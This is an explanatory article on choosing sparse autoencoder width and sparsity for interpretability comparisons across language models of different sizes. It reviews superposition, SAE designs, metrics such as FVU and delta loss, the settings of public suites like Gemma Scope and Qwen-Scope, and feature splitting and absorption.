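# Choosing sparse autoencoder width and sparsity when comparing language models of different sizes

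## Background: what width and sparsity are, and what a comparison across model sizes assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries have a meaning that people can recognise. Whoever trains an SAE must choose how many entries the dictionary has (its width) and how many may be active at a time (its sparsity). These choices need particular care when researchers use SAEs to compare language models of different sizes, because they can create differences between the dictionaries that don't reflect differences between the models.

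### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector per token, called the activation. SAEs usually work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. The number of entries in the vector is the hidden size, which is generally larger in larger models. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the hidden size is 512 for the model with 70 million parameters and 1,024 for the one with 410 million.

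Such vectors are hard to interpret one number at a time. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition. In this account, the model represents many separate properties of the text, called features, and gives each one a direction in the activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small artificial networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions if each feature is absent from most inputs. The directions then overlap, so the features interfere slightly with one another.

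An example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ gives the first feature, and the positive part of $-h$ gives the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. With $p = 0.01$, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Both storing features this way and recovering them therefore depend on sparsity.

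### How an SAE works, and how it becomes sparse

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, put the task this way. Each activation is a sum of unknown feature directions, most of them with a coefficient of zero, and the aim is to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for every one. An SAE attempts this in two steps. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ entries, the encoder computes how strongly each entry is active, and the decoder adds the entries up again:

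$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ activation strengths, nearly all of them zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from going negative and, in newer designs, also decides which of them survive. Training minimises a loss of the form

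$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

in which the first term punishes poor reconstruction, $S$ punishes having too much active, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

The early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the activation strengths. This penalty is easy to train with, but it grows with the strength of each active entry, so it pulls them all towards zero and makes the reconstruction worse. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction and the number of active entries unchanged. The usual fix is to keep every decoder direction at length one.

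Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the trainer chooses the number of active entries directly. However, every token gets the same number, regardless of how much there is to describe in it. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths. The average is still $k$ per token, but in one of their SAEs some tokens used a single entry and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

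JumpReLU, the design in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each entry a learned threshold $\theta$. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. The penalty is the number of active entries, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$. Because this number changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would change if a threshold moved slightly.

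For comparisons, the practical difference between these designs is whether the trainer sets the sparsity or measures it after training. With an L1 penalty or the basic JumpReLU loss, the trainer sets $\lambda$, which determines the number of active entries only indirectly. The same $\lambda$ may not give the same sparsity on two models, because the reconstruction term grows with the size of the activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, therefore rescales all activations to a common average size. Reaching a chosen sparsity still takes a sweep over $\lambda$. Bussmann and colleagues object that earlier JumpReLU evaluations picked the nearest SAE from such a sweep and so compared dictionaries of clearly different sparsity. A later variant of the penalty pushes the number of active entries towards a target.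 *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor release for Gemma 3, uses this variant and offers the same widths and target sparsities for every model size.

### Latents, features and the quantities that describe an SAE

Much of the early literature uses "feature" both for a property that the model represents and for an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entry a "latent" instead. The distinction matters here because the trainer chooses the number of latents before training, whereas the number of features is unknown. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million latents, but many of them probably overlap, and the total is a better measure of the effort that went into the release than of how much Gemma 2 represents.

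The width of an SAE is its number of latents, $M$ in the equations above. The expansion factor is the width divided by the hidden size of the subject model (the language model under study). Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 to 256, which gave them 512 to 131,072 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and in a TopK SAE it equals $k$.

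Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, while only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained with countermeasures. They also cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. An SAE's stated width is therefore an upper limit on the number of latents it actually uses.

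Two measures describe how much the SAE loses. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in many models one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the overall FVU can be low even when they reconstruct the other directions poorly. The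 direction's share was 93.4% in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 96.4% in the one with 1.4 billion and 95.7% in the one with 6.9 billion. By their formula, an FVU of 0.01 in all three models would leave roughly 15%, 28% and 23% of the variance in the other directions unexplained, respectively.

Delta loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. The result is hard to interpret in absolute terms. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their largest SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Yet the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss added by setting the activations to zero.

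For example, a subject model with a hidden size of 2,048 might have an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. The expansion factor is then 16. On a typical token, 50 latents are active, or 0.15% of the dictionary, and the SAE reconstructs the 2,048 activation values from the strengths and directions of those latents. L0 is 2.4% of the hidden size. If the activations have an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 20, the FVU is 0.2. If the model's prediction loss rises from 2.50 to 2.58 when the reconstructions replace the original activations, the delta loss is 0.08.

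### What a comparison across sizes compares

Suppose someone reports that larger models have more specific features, after measuring a small model's features with one SAE and a large model's features with another. Each measurement depends on both the model and the SAE, so the difference between the measurements may come from either.

The natural precaution is to use the same settings for both, but once the hidden sizes differ, "the same settings" has more than one meaning. Let the second model have a hidden size of 4,096. Its trainer could copy the width, or copy the expansion factor, or copy the expansion factor and scale L0 up as well:

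| | Small model | Large model, same width and L0 | Large model, same expansion factor and L0 | Large model, same expansion factor, L0 scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Width | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Expansion factor | 16 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| L0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| L0 as a share of hidden size | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Tokens on which the average latent is active | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

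The bottom row follows from arithmetic, since the average latent is active on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by width. If both models use the same expansion factor and an L0 of 50, the average latent in the large model fires half as often as in the small one. Anyone who treats rare firing as a sign of specificity will then find more specific features in the large model, regardless of what the two models are like. Using the same width for both models avoids this effect but may introduce another. Bricken and colleagues expect small models to have fewer true features than large ones. If so, equal widths could cover most of the small model's features but a much smaller share of the large model's.

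Differences in dictionary width complicate published comparisons. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classifies latents by their role in the model's computation, and a smaller share of them passes its thresholds in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama dictionary has 32,768 latents and the Gemma dictionary has 16,384. If 1,000 latents passed in each, the pass rates would be about 3% and 6%. The paper offers this as one possible cause. Another is that the wider dictionary may split a role among several latents, none of which scores high enough to pass (a case of feature splitting).

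*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares a Pythia model with Mamba, which has a different architecture. The Pythia dictionary has 32,768 latents (an expansion factor of 64 on 512 dimensions), while the Mamba dictionary has 12,288 (a factor of 16 on 768 dimensions). The paper acknowledges this mismatch as a confound but argues that the pattern found in Mamba is too structured to come from dictionary size. Training a second Mamba dictionary at another width would test this more directly.

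Matching by width is also common. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses about 16,000 latents for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so the expansion factor falls as the models grow. It repeats the analysis on the largest model with a dictionary sixteen times as wide, and separately with a higher L0, and the hierarchy of effects stays the same. This is good evidence that the result for the 27-billion-parameter model does not depend on its settings. However, the paper runs this check on only one model, and a gap between models could still change if the smaller ones responded differently to a change in width.

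Besides width, expansion factor, L0 and L0 as a share of hidden size, one could try to match reconstruction error across models by training several dictionaries for each model and choosing those with similar FVU or delta loss. This tends to conflict with holding width and L0 equal. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed $k$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

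One could also train the SAEs on the same number of tokens. In the same experiments, the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens. SAEs of different widths trained on the same number of tokens can therefore end up at different distances from convergence. The trainer directly controls the width, the number of tokens and, in most current designs, L0. The expansion factor, the L0 share and the error depend on those choices and on the subject model. When the hidden sizes differ, no choice makes all six quantities equal.

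## What the released suites chose for each model size

Training SAEs for every layer of a language model takes a lot of compute. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Researchers comparing models therefore often use SAEs released by another team, along with that team's choices of width and sparsity.

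*Gemma Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* cover Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Alibaba's Qwen models have two suites. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller suite for Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and promise to release the weights later.

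The table lists the residual-stream SAEs in each suite. K stands for 1,024 latents and M for 1,024K, so 64K is 65,536 latents, which appears as 65K in some of the reports.

| Suite | Model | Hidden size | Width | Expansion factor | L0 | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16K to 1M | 7.1 to 455 | Several per width | All 26 at 16K and 64K, one or three at other widths | 4B at 16K, 16B at 1M, otherwise 8B |
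| | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16K to 1M | 4.6 to 293 | Several per width | All 42 at 16K and 128K, one or three at other widths | 4B at 16K, 16B at 1M, otherwise 8B |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 128K | 28.4 | Several | 10, 22, 34 | 8B |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32K, 128K | 8, 32 | 50 | All 32 | Not given |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 16K to 1M | 25.6 to 1,638 | 10 to 150 | All, with more settings on four | Not given |
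| | Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 16K to 1M | 14.2 to 910 | 10 to 150 | As above | Not given |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 16K to 1M | 6.4 to 410 | 10 to 150 | As above | Not given |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 16K to 1M | 4.3 to 273 | 10 to 150 | As above | Not given |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 16K to 1M | 3.0 to 195 | 10 to 150 | As above | Not given |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50, 100 | All 28 | Not given |
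| | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64K | 16 | 50, 100 | All 36 | Not given |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50, 100 | All 24 | Not given |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 64K | 16 | 50, 100 | All 32 | Not given |
| | Qwen3.5-27B (instruction-tuned) | 5,120 | 80K | 16 | 50, 100 | All 64 | Not given |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K, 128K | 16, 64 | 50 at 32K, 100 at 128K | All 48 | Not given |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K, 128K | 16, 64 | 50 at 32K, 100 at 128K | All 40 | Not given |
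| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 16K, 64K | 8, 32 | 80, 160 | All 28 | 5B |
| | Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 16K | 6.4 | 80 | All 36 | 7B |
| | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64K | 16 | 160 | 0 to 8 | 9B |

### The same widths for every model

McDougall and colleagues used one grid of settings for all five sizes of Gemma 3. On every layer, they trained SAEs with widths of 16K and 256K and L0 targets of 10 and 100. On four layers of each model, they trained SAEs with widths of 16K, 64K, 256K and 1M and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. These four layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, so researchers can compare layers at the same relative depth across model sizes. SAEs with 1M latents exist only for the residual stream.

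The expansion factor therefore falls as the models grow. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints the architectures of the 1B and 27B models, with hidden sizes of 1,152 and 5,376. Google's documentation page *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* gives 2,560 for the 4B model, and a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *head_dim in config*, gives 640 for the 270M model. The 12B model has a hidden size of 3,840. Dividing the widths by these numbers gives the following expansion factors:

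| Gemma 3 model | 16K | 64K | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 25.6 | 102.4 | 409.6 | 1,638.4 |
| 1B | 14.2 | 56.9 | 227.6 | 910.2 |
| 4B | 6.4 | 25.6 | 102.4 | 409.6 |
| 12B | 4.3 | 17.1 | 68.3 | 273.1 |
| 27B | 3.0 | 12.2 | 48.8 | 195.0 |

At any given width, the expansion factor for the 270M model is 8.4 times that for the 27B model. The widest SAE for the 270M model has about 1.3 billion parameters, five times as many as the model itself. A target L0 of 50 is 7.8% of the hidden size at 270M and 0.9% at 27B.

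The grid also allows some comparisons at equal expansion factor. The 4B model's hidden size is exactly four times the 270M model's, and each width on the grid is four times the one before. So the 270M model at 16K and the 4B model at 64K both have an expansion factor of 25.6, and their factors match again at the next two widths. A researcher can therefore check whether a result for this pair holds both at equal width and at equal expansion factor. Other pairs match only roughly. For example, the 1B model at 16K with an L0 target of 10 is close to the 27B model at 64K with a target of 50, both in expansion factor (14.2 and 12.2) and in L0 as a share of hidden size (0.87% and 0.93%).

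The released SAEs vary more in L0 than the list of targets suggests. In their model card for the instruction-tuned 4B model, McDougall and colleagues describe the L0 settings as "small" (10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "large" (60 to 150). Two SAEs labeled "medium" could thus differ in L0 by a factor of two. Each SAE's configuration file gives the exact value, which comparisons between models should use instead of the label. The card recommends a width of 64K or 256K and a medium L0 for most purposes.

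### Width in proportion to hidden size

*Qwen-Scope* uses an expansion factor of 16 for all its dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token). The width is 32K for the models with a hidden size of 2,048, 64K for those with 4,096, and 80K for the 27B model, whose hidden size is 5,120. Each dense model has SAEs with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ on every layer.

The average latent fires less often in the larger models because $k$ stays the same while the width grows, as in the worked example in the background section. A researcher can avoid part of this effect by comparing Qwen3-1.7B at $k = 50$ with Qwen3-8B at $k = 100$, which also equalises L0 as a share of hidden size. The 27B model would need $k = 125$ to match that share.

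Within either Qwen series, no two dense models of different hidden sizes have SAEs of the same width, so checking for a trend across the dense models at equal width requires training new SAEs. The Qwen Team also trained its SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest dense model, on the instruction-tuned version, but used the base versions of all the other models. A difference between Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B could therefore come from size or from instruction tuning. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem for Gemma 3 by releasing SAEs for both versions of every model.

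The remaining two models in the suite are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on a token. Its hidden size is 2,048, the same as that of Qwen3-1.7B, so an expansion factor of 16 gives both models 32K latents. The Qwen Team also trained SAEs with a factor of 64 on its mixture-of-experts models to capture finer structure. These wider SAEs have $k = 100$ and the narrower ones have $k = 50$, so a difference in their results could come from the width, the sparsity or both. An SAE with 128K latents and $k = 50$ would separate the two effects, but the suite doesn't include one.

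The narrower SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same hidden size, width, expansion factor and $k$, so none of these settings can explain a difference between the two models. The models still differ in architecture, depth (28 and 48 layers) and number of parameters.

### Suites that follow neither rule

Lieberum and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The first set has 16K latents for both models, an expansion factor of about 7 for the 2B model and about 5 for the 9B model. The second set has 64K latents for the 2B model (a factor of about 28) and 128K for the 9B model (about 37), so the two models match in neither width nor expansion factor. They also trained SAEs of several widths, from 16K to 512K, on one middle layer of each model so that researchers could study how latents change with width. The next section covers what they found.

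The 27B model has SAEs at three layers, each with 128K latents. Lieberum and colleagues give no reason for this narrower coverage. Storage is a likely one, since 8 billion tokens' worth of activations from a single site in one layer of the smaller 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Because the suite has only one width for the 27B model, nobody can use it to test whether a finding about that model depends on dictionary size.

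A researcher can still vary the SAE used for the 2B model. The 27B model's hidden size is exactly twice the 2B model's, so 2B SAEs with 64K latents match the 27B model's expansion factor of 28.4, while those with 128K latents match its SAE width. Both widths are available at layer 12, near the middle of the 2B model, and all of these SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens. A researcher could compare each 2B width with the SAE at layer 22 of the 27B model, which is at about the same relative depth. If the difference between the models changes sign when only the 2B SAE changes, it isn't safe to attribute that difference to model size.

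Matching L0 is harder in this suite because the trainers set the sparsity penalty and measured L0 afterwards. Google's *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res* repository lists SAEs for layer 34 of the 27B model with L0 values of 21, 38, 72, 155, 333 and 785. To match an SAE with an L0 of 50, a researcher has to choose between 38 and 72, or estimate the result from both.

The Qwen3-Instruct SAE settings vary across models without a clear pattern. The 1.7B and 4B models both have SAEs with 16K latents and an L0 of 80, while the 1.7B and 8B models both have SAEs with 64K latents and an L0 of 160. The 4B and 8B models share neither width nor L0, so no single setting covers all three sizes. The 8B model has SAEs only on its first nine layers, and He, Wang and colleagues plan to add the rest. They mention the resources needed for training and evaluation as a limitation, but don't explain why the widths and L0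 values differ.

For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues trained SAEs on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 32, which give widths of 32K and 128K. The suite therefore can't show how anything changes with size within the Llama family, and it is useful here only for comparisons between families. They included more than one width because, they say, studies of feature splitting and of very rare features need dictionaries of several sizes. Llama-3.1-8B has the same hidden size as Qwen3-8B, and both suites offer $k = 50$. The Qwen width of 64K lies between the two Llama widths. This gives a rough check, since a difference between the two models is more convincing if the Qwen result falls outside the range of the two Llama results.

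Even when SAEs share the same $k$, their L0 needs checking on the text that a study uses. After training, He, Shu and colleagues replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, so L0 could vary between tokens and 50 became its average over the training text. On long documents, L0 rose to 55 by the last 1,024 of 8,192 tokens, where the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data.

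Suites can still differ in other ways after width and L0 are matched. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire often, and a strong version of it could remove every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. He, Shu and colleagues only aimed to keep such latents below 2% of the dictionary. Counts of very frequent latents in Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1 would therefore partly reflect these training decisions. The two Qwen suites also differ in SAE type and training data. Qwen-Scope uses TopK SAEs and Alibaba's own pretraining data, while He, Wang and colleagues use JumpReLU SAEs and FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text. Comparing a base model from one suite with its instruction-tuned version from the other would mix the effect of tuning with the effects of these differences.

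### The case for each convention

McDougall and colleagues don't say why they chose the same widths for every model. The Qwen Team states that width scales with hidden size in its dense models, but doesn't say why. The arguments below are therefore inferences from what the settings do.

Equal width makes latent counts easier to compare across models, because each count is out of the same total. Suppose that 500 latents respond to chemistry in each of two models. If both dictionaries have 64K latents, they make up 0.76% of each, so both the counts and the percentages match. With Qwen-Scope's widths of 32K and 80K, the same counts would be 1.5% and 0.6%. The counts would still match, but the percentage would be 2.5 times as high for the smaller model. Equal width also means that a search for the best latent on a topic has the same number of candidates in each model. If L0 is equal too, the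 average latent fires equally often in both.

These choices don't make the dictionaries equally complete if larger models have more features. A 16K dictionary is also a smaller multiple of the hidden size in larger models, only three times for Gemma 3 27B. Under the superposition account, a factor of three may not be enough.

An equal expansion factor would give equal coverage if the number of features grew in proportion to hidden size. The geometry of the activation space doesn't support this particular rate of growth. He, Shu and colleagues use a bound on how similar random directions are likely to be. For $F$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, it is unlikely that any pair has a cosine similarity above

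$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. If the cosine similarity between directions is limited to $\epsilon$, a space with $D$ dimensions has room for $F = e^{\epsilon^2 D/12}$ directions. With a limit of about 0.174, 4,096 dimensions allow 32K directions, and 8,192 dimensions allow the square of that, about a billion. At a fixed level of overlap, the room for features therefore grows exponentially with hidden size. The formula describes only capacity, and a model may use a small part of it, but it gives no reason to expect exactly twice as many features in twice as many dimensions.

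The assumption looks even weaker for the mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has far more parameters than Qwen3-1.7B but the same hidden size, so the rule assigns them equally wide dictionaries. The Qwen Team added SAEs with an expansion factor of 64 for the mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that it didn't consider a factor of 16 sufficient for every purpose.

A more practical argument for a fixed expansion factor is that it keeps the SAE about the same size relative to the layer it describes. An SAE has about $2 \times \text{width} \times \text{hidden size}$ parameters, so at a fixed factor its parameter count grows with the square of the hidden size, roughly as the weight matrices of a transformer layer do. A fixed factor is therefore a reasonable way to divide a training budget across models, but the resulting dictionaries may not cover the same share of each model's features.

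Neither convention makes cosine similarities comparable across model sizes. With 16K latents, the bound above is 0.43 for a hidden size of 640 and 0.15 for 5,376. With an expansion factor of 16, it is 0.25 for a hidden size of 2,048 and 0.16 for 5,120. The bound is loose (He, Shu and colleagues found maximum similarities of about half its value in their random test), but a similarity of 0.2 between two latents is still less unusual in a small model than in a large one. A study that groups latents by similarity therefore needs a separate random baseline for each model.

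### Training tokens and reconstruction quality

In *Gemma Scope*, the number of training tokens depends on the SAE's width, not on the model. SAEs with 16K latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 1M on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion. SAEs of equal width therefore have equal numbers of training tokens, but matching SAEs by expansion factor can make these numbers differ. For example, the 2B model's 16K SAEs have an expansion factor of 7.1. The nearest match in the 9B model has 32K latents and a factor of 9.1, but was trained on twice as many tokens.

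The number of training tokens also grows more slowly than the width, increasing by a factor of 4 as the width increases by a factor of 64, from 16K to 1M. If the exponents that Gao and colleagues measured applied here, the 1M SAEs would need 12 to 15 times as many tokens as the 16K ones to converge. Those exponents come from other models and a different SAE design, and 4 billion tokens may have been more than the narrow SAEs needed. Still, a difference between the narrowest and widest SAEs may partly reflect how close each was to convergence.

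He, Wang and colleagues used 5, 7 and 9 billion training tokens for their three models, so the amount of training rises with model size. The reports on *Llama Scope*, *Gemma Scope 2* and *Qwen-Scope* give no token counts. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the earlier training method, which suggests similar token counts, but they don't confirm this.

Reconstruction quality would help to show whether dictionaries with different settings describe their models equally well. Only two of the suites report it for every model size they cover, and one of these has a single size:

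- **Gemma Scope:** Lieberum and colleagues plot both delta loss and FVU against L0 for the 2B, 9B and 27B models.
- **Llama Scope:** He, Shu and colleagues evaluate all 256 of their SAEs, including those for other parts of each layer. Their "explained variance" divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, where FVU uses the squared distance from the mean. Subtracting it from 1 therefore gives a lower error than FVU would whenever the mean activation isn't zero.
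- **Gemma Scope 2:** McDougall and colleagues show reconstruction curves only for the 1B model, although their plots of how often latents fire cover several sizes.
- **Qwen-Scope:** The Qwen Team reports that almost all its SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents, but its account of the training includes neither FVU nor delta loss.
- **Qwen3-Instruct SAEs:** He, Wang and colleagues report the share of variance explained and the delta loss for the 1.7B and 4B models, but not for the 8B model.

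Anyone who compares sizes with *Gemma Scope 2* or *Qwen-Scope* therefore has to measure reconstruction quality first, on the same text for each model. For Qwen, the choice of tokens also matters, because the Qwen Team left activations with extremely large norms out of the training data. These activations occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a sequence. An evaluation that includes them would test the SAEs on activations of a kind they were not trained on, and would do so more often for some models than for others.

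## Feature splitting: why latents found at different widths do not correspond

Some latents in a 16K dictionary reappear almost unchanged in a 64K dictionary, while others are replaced by several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues first reported this in a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, and called it feature splitting. They looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain characters, in three of their dictionaries. The dictionary with 512 latents had one, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

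The three latents in the wider dictionary each fired on part of what the single latent had covered. One fired mostly on letters within base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text. At least one of these distinctions reflects how the model makes predictions. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another, and the digit latent gives digits much less weight as the next token.

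Bricken and colleagues found that latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next, so a latent in a wide dictionary need not correspond to a single latent in a narrow one.

### Why training rewards specific latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the incentive with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length one. The activation for a blue square is then the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to reconstruct this activation. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, whose direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square".

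| For one coloured shape | Six general latents | Nine specific latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents needed | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error with two active latents allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with one active latent allowed | 1 | 0 |
| L1 penalty (sum of activation strengths) | 2 | 1.41 |

With two active latents allowed, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. With only one, the general dictionary must leave out either the colour or the shape, which loses half of the activation's squared length, while the specific dictionary loses nothing. An L1 penalty also favours the specific dictionary, because one latent at strength 1.41 adds less to the penalty than two at strength 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally, for two latents, that if the reconstruction is equally good, both the L1 penalty and the TopK limit favour letting one latent take over the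 other's share.

Specific latents use up width, however. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 general latents or 100 specific ones, so splitting is worthwhile only when a dictionary has latents to spare. As a rough example, suppose coloured shapes appear on 10% of tokens and each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, on the same scale as the squared error. Replacing six general latents (three colours and three shapes) with nine specific ones removes one active latent on those tokens, which lowers the loss by an average of 0.01 per token. The three extra latents could instead cover three features that the dictionary still misses. Each would lower the loss by 0.9 whenever its feature occurs (an error of 1, minus 0.1 for the active latent). The two uses lower the loss equally if each missing feature occurs on about 0.37% of tokens, and splitting lowers it more if the missing features are rarer.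 Wide dictionaries have already covered the frequent features, so more of their additional width goes into splitting.

### Absorption, hedging and new features

Splitting is one of four changes that can occur when a dictionary grows:

| Effect of widening | In the narrower dictionary | In the wider dictionary | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One general latent | Several specific latents and no general one | Sparsity |
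| Absorption | A general latent fires on all its cases | The general latent remains but skips cases that a specific latent has taken over | Sparsity |
| Hedging undone | A latent's direction includes parts of correlated features | Those features have their own latents, and the old direction is cleaner | Reconstruction error |
| New feature | No latent covers the feature | A latent covers it | Reconstruction error |

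Absorption is easy to miss because the general latent still looks right. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced it with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present on 25%. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was present, and the latent for the rare feature reconstructed both. This lowers the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 without losing accuracy.

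Researchers found the same pattern in language models. In a Gemma Scope SAE with 16K latents, a latent for words that start with S didn't fire on "short", and a latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

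Chanin and colleagues compared *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 16K and 64K latents and found more absorption in the wider and sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher than measured, because they counted a case only if one latent clearly took over and the general latents didn't fire at all. They also found ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. Ordinary splitting does less harm because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

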